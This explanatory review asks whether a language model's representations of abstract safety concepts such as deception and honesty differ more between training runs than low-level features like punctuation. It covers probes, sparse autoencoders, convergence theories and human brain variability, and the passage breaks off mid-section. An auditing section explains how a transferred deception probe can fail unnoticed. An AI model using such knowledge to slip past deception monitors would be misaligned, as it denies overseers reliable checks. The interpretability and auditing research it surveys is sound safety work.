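# Whether Abstract Safety-Relevant Concepts Vary More Across Training Runs Than Low-Level Features

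## What it would mean for a concept to be shared across training runs

In neural network research, universality is the degree to which separately trained networks represent the same things internally. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values usually end up behaving much alike, though the numbers inside them look unrelated. Researchers disagree about how much of that internal difference is superficial. Part of the disagreement, which matters for AI safety, is whether representations of concepts such as honesty, harm and intent vary more between training runs (each a complete training of a model) than representations of simple properties such as spelling, punctuation or the edges in a picture.

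### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the list that leaves the last layer determines the model's guess at the next token. The list at one layer, for one input, is called an activation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "dog", for which a model may encode in those numbers that the thing is an animal, is a pet and has four legs. Researchers call such encoded properties features.

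The layers compute with weights, which start out random. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and sometimes the order of the data. To isolate the effect of chance, researchers train the same model design on the same data with several seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained with different seeds.

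A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher might run a thousand favourable and a thousand unfavourable reviews through a model, keep the activation at the last token of each, and find the weights *w* that best separate the two sets. A new review with activation *h* then gets the score *w*·*h*, a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. A concept vector is simpler to compute. It is the average activation on favourable reviews minus the average on unfavourable ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the concept vector would be (2, 0). In steering, researchers add a positive multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which should make the text more favourable.

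The best probe and the best steering vector for a concept are generally different directions, because a good probe discounts directions along which examples with the same label vary widely. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six combinations of concept and model, the direction that read the concept best was not the one that steered it best.

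Unlike probes and concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a network has more properties to represent than neurons. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called dictionary features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. The word "dog" might activate one feature for pets and another for short nouns, and leave nearly all the rest at zero.

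### Five senses of "shared"

Suppose runs A and B have each produced a model, and a researcher wants to know whether both models contain a concept of deception. In the weakest sense, they do if probes can decode deception from both models' activations. To test this, the researcher trains one probe on A's activations and another on B's, and checks whether each can tell deceptive texts from honest ones. If both can, the information is present in both models, but the researcher still doesn't know whether either model uses it or whether they store it in at all similar ways.

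A stronger claim is that two models relate concepts to one another in the same way. For example, both might represent deceptive texts as close to evasive ones and far from recipes. This pattern of distances is called a model's representational geometry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems by correlating their tables of distances. Two models can match perfectly on this measure even if they have no activation values in common, because rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances between them.

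Moving a tool from A to B also requires translating between their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that the internal coordinates of small language models differing only in seed are related by a rotation that looks random. A direction from A is therefore meaningless in B until it is translated. The usual method is to run ordinary text through both models, fit a linear map so that B's activation is roughly *M* times A's activation plus a constant, and test whether A's mapped direction for deception can replace B's own. A concept vector is a displacement, so it is multiplied by *M*. A probe needs a map *N* fitted the other way, which translates B's activation *h* into A's coordinates so that A's probe *w* can score it: *w*·(*N h*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred between models from three developers kept 81–91% of the above-chance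 performance of the target's own probe. Transferred concept vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine of those pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds fixed in advance.

A match of this kind is weaker evidence when the map is less constrained. A rotation preserves distances and angles, but a general linear map may not. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that when activations have more dimensions than there are test inputs, a measure that allows any invertible linear map will treat practically all sets of activations as equivalent. In that case, a match is evidence only if it holds on texts that weren't used to fit the map.

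Sharing a dictionary feature is a stricter requirement, because the same entry must represent deception in both models. Differences in coordinates can distort this test too. When McCann applied an SAE trained on one seed to the activations of another, it reconstructed them worse than a constant guess would have, but a single rotation restored nearly all of the lost quality. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for four language models, in which 88 of the 90 entries examined represented the same concept in all four. This is an easier test than matching separately trained dictionaries, because a joint dictionary is designed to find common entries.

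The strongest of the five claims is that the concept plays the same causal role in behaviour. *SharedSAE* tests this directly. For each of 280 entries, the experimenters added each model's own version of the direction to its activations, listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most, and measured how much the lists overlapped. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that information can be decodable from a model's activations without affecting its behaviour. Their probe for whether a model would answer a question correctly transferred to other models with 66% accuracy, yet deleting the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. But the probe seems too weak to support that conclusion. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so the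 probe had found little for the deletion to remove.

A concept that is shared in a stricter sense is not always shared in the looser ones. For example, an SAE can split one concept across several dictionary features, so a concept vector might map well and steer well even though no single feature matches it.

Much of the literature uses a coarser division from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality holds that models trained in similar ways learn the same features and the same circuits, meaning the pathways that connect features and produce a behaviour. Weak universality holds that models follow common principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features. They tested this on small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two permutations of five objects. All the networks they analysed used the same method, which was to turn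 each permutation into a matrix, multiply the matrices and read off the answer. Several families of matrices work for this, and across 50 seeds on the permutation task, networks varied in which families they used and how many. The simplest family, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd, was among the most common. But networks also learned larger families, and they favoured simpler ones only loosely, though the experimenters had expected a firm preference.

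Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, cite the same experiment and also find support for weak universality but not strong universality. Matching geometry, or directions that match after a map is applied, is enough for weak universality. Lan and colleagues classify their own finding as weak universality, since their dictionaries have similar geometry but different individual entries. Strong universality requires the same dictionary features to play the same causal role.

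### What counts as abstract

"Abstract" sometimes means late in the network, since image networks detect edges in their early layers and whole objects in later ones. In language models, depth is not a reliable measure of abstraction, because the late layers are close to the output, which is a word. Gurnee and colleagues found a large family of late-layer neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers.

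Psychologists and neuroscientists more often use "abstract" to mean distant from sensory experience. "Hammer" is concrete and "justice" is abstract because nobody can see or pick up justice.

For safety purposes, an abstract concept is a property that many different inputs can express with no surface form in common. Lying is an example, since a lie can be about money or medicine, in English or Korean, and two lies need not share a word. A low-level feature is a property close to the input, such as an edge, a substring, a punctuation mark, or a single word. This use of "abstract" differs from the one that means "not perceptible by the senses." A detector for the string "justice" is a low-level feature, even though justice itself can't be seen or touched. The concept of a dog is concrete in the sensory meaning but still counts as abstract here, because a sentence can convey it by mentioning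 only barking and a fetched stick.

Features can be hard to classify as low-level or abstract. A dictionary feature that fires most strongly on exclamation marks looks low-level, and Lan and colleagues found that features with punctuation among their top triggers matched poorly across models. They suggest that the activation at a punctuation mark may hold information from the preceding words, so one model's "exclamation mark" feature might track names while another's tracks food. If they are right, counting such features as low-level would make low-level features look less stable than they are.

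### What changes between two runs

Gurnee and colleagues list many ways two models can differ, including seed, size, architecture, data and fine-tuning, and they treat a change of seed as the smallest difference. Four sources of variation matter in the comparisons that bear on safety concepts.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Two pretraining runs that differ only in seed isolate the effect of chance on what a model learns from scratch. Developers then adjust the pretrained model in a shorter stage called fine-tuning, for instance to make it answer questions politely. Two fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model begin from identical weights, so a concept already present has less room to change. The interpretability tool also has its own seed, which can greatly affect the results. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), retraining an SAE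 with a new seed reproduced 91.8% of a 512-entry dictionary but only 54.5% of one with 32,768 entries. The last source of variation is the model family, one developer's line of models, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Families differ in data and design as well as in seed.

A study that compares separately trained SAEs on a Llama chat model and a Qwen chat model varies all four at once. If honesty matched worse than punctuation between the two models, the reason could equally be chance in pretraining, fine-tuning on different ideas of an honest answer, or large and unstable SAEs.

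### The hypothesis, corrected for noise

The hypothesis is that agreement between training runs falls as concepts become more abstract. In statistical terms, this is an interaction between training run and level of abstraction. Poor agreement on honesty alone does not establish it, because agreement on punctuation might be just as poor.

One way to measure how closely two training runs agree on a concept is to build a probe for it in each run, score the same thousand texts with both probes, and correlate the scores. The correlation will fall short of 1 partly because each probe is an imperfect measurement that depends on the examples used to build it. A fresh batch of deceptive texts, for example, would yield a slightly different probe for deception. The networks themselves add little noise, since the same input gives the same activations nearly every time. Error from the choice of examples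 is likely to be larger for abstract concepts, because people disagree more about whether a text is deceptive than about whether it contains a semicolon.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from signal and not from noise, a definition that *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues*, a paper on gene expression, sets out plainly. For a probe, a researcher can estimate it by building two probes in the same run from separate examples and correlating their scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction, which Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) review in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, then gives:

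corrected agreement = raw agreement ÷ √(reliability in run A × reliability in run B)

When the two reliabilities are equal, the correction divides by that value. Neuroscientists apply the same correction when they compare networks with brains. For example, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* estimates reliability from repeated scans of the same listener.

Correcting for measurement noise can greatly reduce an apparent difference in agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that raw agreement between two runs is 0.81 for a low-level feature and 0.56 for an abstract concept, and that reliability in both runs is 0.9 for the feature and 0.7 for the concept. Corrected agreement is then 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0.90 for the feature and 0.56 ÷ 0.7 = 0.80 for the concept. The gap falls from 0.25 to 0.10, so 0.15 of it was noise, and the raw gap overstated the support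 for the hypothesis. The reliabilities also set a noise ceiling, the highest raw agreement one could expect even from two runs with identical concepts. The ceiling for the abstract concept is 0.7, so a researcher who compared 0.56 with 1 would greatly underestimate how similar the concept is in the two runs.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two runs are independent. If both probes are trained on the same mislabelled examples, they share mistakes and their agreement looks better than it is. The correction also becomes erratic when reliability is low. Rouder and colleagues simulated noisy psychological tasks with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, with about a tenth above 1, the maximum possible correlation. Concepts such as intent may well have reliability this low, and in that case it is better to collect more examples than to rely on the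 formula.

### Why the answer matters for auditing

Every new model comes from a new training run, and usually a new recipe. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers build each interpretability tool for one model, usually from labelled examples, and start again for the next. An auditor with a good deception probe for last year's model would prefer to reuse it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a problem of transportability, a term from causal inference for when an effect found in one setting holds in another. Its example is a steering vector that induces honesty in GPT-4 and may or may not work in other models. A failed transfer could go unnoticed, because low scores from the old probe could mean either that the new model is honest or that the probe is reading a direction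 that no longer has anything to do with deception. An auditor could check transfer on something easier, such as punctuation or sentiment, but if abstract concepts vary more between runs, success there would be weak evidence that the deception probe transfers.

Armstrong and colleagues transferred tools between 110 ordered pairs of models, and their results suggest that some such failures come from the map rather than the models. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, a transferred direction for picking out correct answers achieved only 16% of the gain that the target model's own direction gave on a set of science questions. Adding unlabelled text of the kind the tool has to read (questions followed by candidate answers) to the fitting data raised that to 88%. A direction that governs whether a model refuses requests showed the same pattern.

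## Theoretical reasons to expect agreement or disagreement

Most theories about shared representations compare different kinds of systems, such as image models with language models, or machines with people, rather than two training runs. Applied to two runs on the same data, they give conflicting predictions about how abstraction affects agreement between the runs. One implies that abstract concepts should match better than many low-level features.

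### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a single statistical model of the world, even when their data and objectives differ. They reason that images and texts are partial records of the same world, and that better models should recover more of it.

They propose three causes of convergence. A model trained on more tasks has fewer representations available to it, because one representation has to work for every task. A larger model is more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they grow, which should keep even a very large network from learning an unusual one. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasizes the first cause. It argues that convergence requires tasks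 diverse enough to cover the structure of the data, and that limits on energy or computation may even help.

The mathematical argument concerns an idealised contrastive learner, a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best solution gives any two observations *a* and *b* a dot product equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

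PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

If two things occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the dot product of their learned vectors is log 4. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. Any two images would then occur together exactly as often as their captions, so an image learner and a text learner would learn the same dot products. These determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so the two learners' representations would have the same geometry.

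The one-to-one assumption is false for real images and captions. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a photograph, and they accept that the hypothesis needs more nuance for abstract concepts. But this objection matters little for two runs of one language model, since both train on the same sentences. The argument predicts that, with enough training, the two runs will agree fully on both punctuation and honesty.

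The evidence is more disputed than the mathematics. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found each item's nearest neighbours in an image model and in a language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Wider networks look more similar on many measures even when their representations are independent, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of captions with images and counted only similarity above the shuffled level. The growth in similarity with model size then largely vanished for global measures, which compare all the distances at once,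 but agreement about which items are neighbours persisted. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since two models can agree on which items are near each other but disagree on how near they are.

Neighbour agreement can be high only because the collection is small. If there is only one other picture of a car, both models will pick it. In a large collection, an image model may retrieve a car in the same pose while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Agreement between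 models trained on the same kind of data held steady as the collection grew, and those pairs are more like two models trained from different seeds.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of this dispute to differences in how strict the measures are. Comparing ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than comparing ten out of 1,024. They also found that correcting the best score over all layers can erase a trend. In one family of Llama models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the correction did not change the trend's sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question. They also proved, in two simplified settings, that what matches between separately trained models depends on the training procedure and the objective. For example, two different contrastive objectives lead to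 the same ordering of distances but not the same distances. Several of the predictions failed in real networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

Usama and Chang are more sceptical. The language models they compared were more alike before training (0.864) than after it (0.612) on centred kernel alignment, a global measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. They infer that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. This seems premature. Untrained networks may match simply because they change their inputs very little, and the width effect may inflate both figures. They also found that agreement was concentrated in layers that process the input, before the model's decision forms, which bears more directly on the hypothesis. They compare this to mammals, which share edge detectors in early visual cortex but differ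 in the systems that use vision to plan and act.

If Koepke and colleagues' result carries over to training runs, agreement should fall as distinctions become finer. This doesn't imply that agreement falls with abstraction, because a distinction can be abstract but coarse, such as truth versus lies, or low-level but fine, such as a hyphen versus an en dash. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a concept is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that matching representations may reflect spurious correlations, and two runs on the same data are exposed to the same ones.

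### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar prediction from physics. A few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume, are enough to predict how a box of gas will affect its surroundings, because chaos wipes out the other details of the molecules' motion. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that most of the world can be summarized this briefly, that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries, and that these include everyday human concepts.

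*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a version of the second claim. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the data with different hidden variables, or latents. Both latents satisfy mediation, meaning that once the latent is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whatever his turns out to be, if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

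Bob's latent accounts for every link between X₁ and X₂, so everything they have in common must pass through it. If Alice's latent is redundant, it is something X₁ and X₂ have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, hers must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which means it is redundant.

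Either half of a document reveals its language, topic and formality, but the second half doesn't reveal whether the first contained a semicolon. If redundancy, meaning the presence of the same information in both halves, favours agreement between training runs, then they should agree more on many abstract properties than on local, low-level ones, which is the opposite of the hypothesis. This argument applies to only some safety concepts. A narrator who lies throughout leaves evidence in both halves, while one false sentence in an honest report leaves evidence in only one.

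Mediation is harder to satisfy. The halves of a document share names, dates and style as well as a topic, so a mediator would have to include all the shared information. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, observe that the theory doesn't explain how this information divides into separate concepts. They also object that the theory considers information but ignores how it is encoded. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Finally, they found no theorem showing that real learners arrive at natural abstractions.

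Wentworth expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete. One mind may have the concept of a tree and another may lack it, but no natural concept is arbitrarily close to "tree" without being the same. Commenters on his post doubted this, and one asked why concepts wouldn't shift continuously with small changes in a learner's values, algorithms or training. If Wentworth is right, a concept from one training run should either match closely in another or be missing from it, whereas if concepts shift continuously, most would drift a little between runs.

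People also dispute whether human values are natural abstractions. Wentworth applies the hypothesis to things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, and argues that those concepts can be specified without a detailed model of human values. One commenter found this more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", since ideas of justice depend partly on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to have alien concepts where it matters most. Yudkowsky himself expects overlap on concepts used only to predict nature, such as electrons, and much less on concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them, including human values.

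That dispute is about people and machines, and much of it does not apply to two runs of the same model, which share a design and train on text by people who already talk about justice. The same commenter noted that an unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because predicting those agents then requires the concept, and Wentworth agreed. Two language models could therefore agree closely on justice even if no alien would share the concept.

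### What next-token prediction can determine

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. For language models, the next-token probabilities determine more about the activations than one might expect. To predict the token after a context *x*, a model takes the dot product of its final activation *f*(*x*) with a weight vector *g*(*y*) for each candidate token *y*, then turns these scores into probabilities:

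*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Suppose runs A and B give identical probabilities in every context. Comparing each token *y* with a fixed reference token *y*₀ cancels the denominator and leaves

*f*_A(*x*)·[*g*_A(*y*) − *g*_A(*y*₀)] = *f*_B(*x*)·[*g*_B(*y*) − *g*_B(*y*₀)]

If activations contain *d* numbers, choose *d* tokens and write this equation for each. Stacking the differences in square brackets as the rows of two matrices, *G*_A and *G*_B, gives *G*_A *f*_A(*x*) = *G*_B *f*_B(*x*). When both matrices are invertible,

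*f*_B(*x*) = *M* *f*_A(*x*), where *M* = *G*_B⁻¹ *G*_A

The same *M* works for every context, so the final activations of the two runs are linear transformations of each other. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published a result of this kind in 2021.

Two models can therefore share a concept even if their raw vectors for it point in unrelated directions. Suppose activations have two numbers and *M* is a quarter turn, which sends (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). If A's concept vector for sentiment is (2, 0), B's is (0, 2), and the two are perpendicular. The models still make the same predictions. If A has the activation (3, 1) and a token difference of (1, 2), its score is 3 + 2 = 5. B then has (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), and its score is 2 + 3 = 5. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size. Comparing raw vectors directly could therefore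 make punctuation and deception look equally unshared between models.

*M* doesn't have to be a rotation. If it sends (*a*, *b*) to (*a* + *b*, *b*), the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Two models can therefore make identical predictions with different distances and angles, and RSA could show a difference between them even if they match perfectly after mapping. Honesty and harmlessness could be perpendicular in one run but not in the next. Training may narrow the possibilities in practice, since McCann found that a rotation was enough to relate small language models with different seeds.

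The proof requires final activations of the same length and enough tokens with independent weight vectors, which are both easy conditions to meet. It also requires the runs to make identical predictions, which is much more demanding. Real runs agree only approximately, and a small average difference in their predictions can hide a large one in rare contexts.

The proof also covers only the final layer, whereas deception probes often read middle layers. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) show what can happen without a linear readout. They trained small transformers to do division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded with seeds that led the network to arrange the numbers in a circle, but other seeds led to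 a different arrangement that worked just as well for the nonlinear output. The middle layers of a language model feed both linear and nonlinear components, so they are only partly constrained.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect activations to human concepts as well as to each other. In their model of language, hidden concepts with a fixed set of values, such as topic, generate both the context and the next token. They prove that

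*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*

where the bracket lists the log probability of each combination of concept values *c* given the context, and *A* and *b* are constants. The relation is exact if the text leaves no doubt about the concepts. If a little doubt remains, it holds approximately, provided that swapping one next token for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

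A semicolon is visible in the text, but Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent can shape a sentence without being visible in it. Their theorem is therefore weakest for concepts like deception, where activations may not match the human concept well. Two runs with identical predictions would still be related by *M*, however, so they would share whatever imprecise mixture they represent intent with.

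### Underspecification and rare concepts

One reason to expect disagreement is that training data rarely determine everything a model learns. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues popularised the term underspecification for cases where many models fit the data and pass the usual tests equally well, yet behave differently on new kinds of input. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite a case in which different training runs of BERT, an early Google language model, generalised differently.

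Rare concepts are especially likely to vary across training runs. The training loss is an average over tokens, so a concept that helps with a fraction *q* of tokens, and lowers the loss by *s* on each, lowers the average by *q* × *s*. Suppose a comma feature and a deception feature each lower the loss by 0.1 when they apply, but the first applies to one token in 20 and the second to one in a million. The comma feature then lowers the average loss by 0.005 and the deception feature by 0.0000001, 50,000 times less. A network with limited capacity will reliably represent the first, but whether it represents the second may depend on the seed. When researchers retrain language models, rare words do diverge more than common ones, and frequency also matters for SAE features.

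A concept that appears in only a small share of the training data can still have many examples. At one token in a million, it would appear a million times in a training set of a trillion tokens. Abstract concepts also appear in many kinds of text. Representing deception helps a model predict novels, court transcripts and fraud reports, so the concept's frequency is the total across all of them. A low-level feature can be rarer than deception, as the word "sextant" probably is. Fine-tuning also changes the frequencies, because developers include many harmful requests to teach a model to refuse them.

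A network could represent a lying witness and a fraudulent email with one shared direction or with two separate ones, and both solutions might predict the next word equally well. Comma detection has no comparable alternatives. This difference is the best theoretical reason to think that abstraction itself makes features vary more across training runs. Huh and colleagues' simplicity argument implies that the shared direction is more likely, but how much more likely depends on how much simpler sharing makes the network.

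A concept that never affects the loss is the extreme case. The identifiability equations imply that two contexts with the same next-token probabilities have the same final activation, so a concept that makes no difference to the prediction doesn't change that activation. If the concept doesn't help predict later tokens either, the loss doesn't determine whether or how the middle layers encode it. Wentworth makes a similar point about minds when he writes that indifference "has a similar effect to lack of data". A probe might still find the concept in both runs, because the input contains the information, but we would have little reason to expect the directions to match after mapping. This applies equally to low-level and abstract properties that don't affect the loss.

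### Separating abstraction from frequency and usefulness

Frequency and predictive usefulness, then, may govern convergence more than abstraction does. Semicolons and deception differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which one matters. A better test would cross the factors, as in these examples:

| | Low-level | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Common and useful | a comma | the topic of a text |
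| Rare, but useful when present | the word "sextant" | a narrator who hides a motive |
| Common, but nearly useless | whether the last sentence had an odd number of letters | whether an anonymous reviewer really visited the restaurant |

If abstraction reduces agreement, the properties in the right-hand column should match worse across training runs than those in the left-hand column, in every row. If agreement depends on frequency instead, the properties in the middle row should match worst in both columns. If it depends on usefulness, the properties in the bottom row should match badly even though they apply to many texts.

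A test would need several pretraining runs that differ only in seed, with many labelled concepts in each cell and agreement corrected for the reliability of each probe. Researchers would count how often each concept occurs in the training text and measure its usefulness outside the runs, for example by how much a separate model's predictions improve when it receives the concept's label. Measuring usefulness by deleting the concept from the runs themselves would be circular, because a run that failed to learn the concept would perform no worse without it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by adding enough examples of deception to the training data to make it as common and as useful as a chosen low-level feature, then pretraining with several new seeds. Any remaining gap in agreement would suggest that abstraction itself is responsible.

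## How much human brains differ in high-level cortex and abstract meaning

Neuroscientists have found that people's brains differ more in association cortex, the high-level regions that combine information from several senses and support reasoning and language, than in the sensory and motor cortex that handles sights, sounds and movements. By analogy, abstract concepts might vary more than low-level features between training runs. The analogy depends on brains differing in what they represent, but much of the evidence is about where functions are located and how regions connect.

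### Position and connections

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain as an indirect sign of neural activity. Before comparing people, researchers usually align their brains anatomically, using software to warp each cortex until its folds match a template. A point on the template then corresponds to roughly the same anatomical place in everyone.

Mueller, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Individual Variability in Functional Connectivity Architecture of the Human Brain*, scanned 23 adults five times each over six months. The participants lay awake with their eyes open and had no task. For each of 1,284 points on the cortex, the researchers computed a connectivity profile, which lists how closely activity at that point rises and falls with activity at every other point. They then calculated:

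variability = (1 − *R*) − *b* × *N* − *c*

Here *R* is the average correlation between different people's profiles for the point. *N* is the instability within a person, calculated as 1 minus the average correlation between that person's profiles from different days. The constants *b* and *c* come from a straight line fitted across all the points, so a point scores high only if people differ there by more than its instability predicts. Spearman's correction also adjusts for noise, but it divides by reliability instead of subtracting a predicted amount.

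Variability was highest in the networks for attention and cognitive control, and lowest in the visual and sensory-motor networks. The default mode network, which is active when people remember, imagine the future or let their minds wander, fell in between. Mueller and colleagues found this surprising because those functions seem to be among the most distinctively human. So even in their data, variability does not simply rise with how abstract a region's function is.

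They suggest that association cortex varies because it matures late and genes constrain its structure less, so individual experience can shape it more. Two training runs on the same data have no such difference in experience. If the explanation is right, the brain result is a better guide to models from different families, which train on different data, than to models that differ only in seed. The pattern isn't universal among mammals. Bergmann, Gofman and colleagues (2020), in *Individual variability in functional connectivity architecture of the mouse brain*, found that mice also have stable individual differences, but these are spread evenly over sensory and association networks.

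Alignment errors could produce the human pattern too, because cortical folds vary more in association areas. When Mueller and colleagues removed the variability that folding could explain, the overall pattern remained. They also compared MT, a visual area that processes motion, with two language areas in the frontal lobe. MT is harder to align, yet it was slightly less variable (0.60, against 0.64 and 0.65).

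But folds are an imperfect guide to function, as more detailed mapping of individuals showed. In *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains*, Gordon, Laumann and colleagues (2017) collected five hours of resting scans and six hours of task scans from each of ten adults. Less than ten minutes of resting data, a typical amount, gave unreliable measurements. With 30 minutes, the average correlation between separate samples from the same person exceeded 0.85, after they excluded one participant who kept falling asleep. All ten people had the same broad layout of networks, but seven had a patch of the salience network that did not appear in the group average. The salience network is linked to noticing important events, and the patch was in a frontal region that neuroscientists had long assigned to the default mode network.

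Gordon and Nelson (2021), in *Three types of individual variation in brain networks*, describe a more dramatic case in Nelson's own brain, where part of a small memory network lay about 30 millimetres from its usual position, on the outer side of the brain instead of the inner surface. Anatomical alignment errors are only about one millimetre, so they can't explain the displacement. A researcher who looked only at the usual location would conclude that Nelson's connections were highly abnormal. Smaller displacements mix signals from neighbouring regions and make connections look weaker than they are, especially when the regions are small.

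Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions*, examined how much differences in the position of regions contribute to the original result. They reproduced the pattern in 677 people, then located corresponding regions in each person. Connectivity profiles varied more where regions also varied more in position (*r* = 0.49), in size (*r* = 0.26) and in the strength of their connections to other matched regions (*r* = 0.55). Visual and auditory regions had fairly consistent positions, but their connections to the rest of the brain varied strongly even after the regions were matched. The contrast between sensory and association cortex therefore holds better for position than for connections.

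None of this shows that people represent different things. Mueller and colleagues' participants had nothing to read, hear or judge, and two people could understand deception identically even if the regions they used were 30 millimetres apart. Artificial networks also have no shared anatomy. McCann found random-looking rotations between seeds, and these move the directions for punctuation and deception alike. The greater variation in position in people's high-level cortex therefore gives little reason to expect a model's abstract features to vary more than its low-level ones.

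Responses in sensory cortex can also differ between people. *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (2025) reports reliable differences between film viewers throughout the visual cortex, even after functional alignment, which matches brains by their responses instead of their folds.

### Three experiments on abstract words

Experiments on word meaning bear more directly on concepts. *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) tested 20 adults on 90 words, comparing their ratings of how the words relate in meaning and the brain activity each word evoked. On both measures, people differed more for more abstract words. How much they differed could be modelled from how much language or sensory experience is associated with a word. This is intuitive, since people can settle what "table" means by pointing at one, but they learn what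 "relationship" means mostly from other people's sentences.

In *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, Botch and Finn (2024) object that Wang and Bi didn't test how consistently each person responds to a word. Unstable responses to abstract words would lower the noise ceiling and could be mistaken for individual differences in meaning.

Botch and Finn used brain scans of 45 people listening to the same four stories, each 7 to 14 minutes long. In an earlier survey, people had rated about 40,000 English words from abstract to concrete. Botch and Finn used these ratings to estimate, for each listener and story, how activity in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, changed as the words became more concrete. They then compared the resulting patterns across stories within each of 191 regions of cortex.

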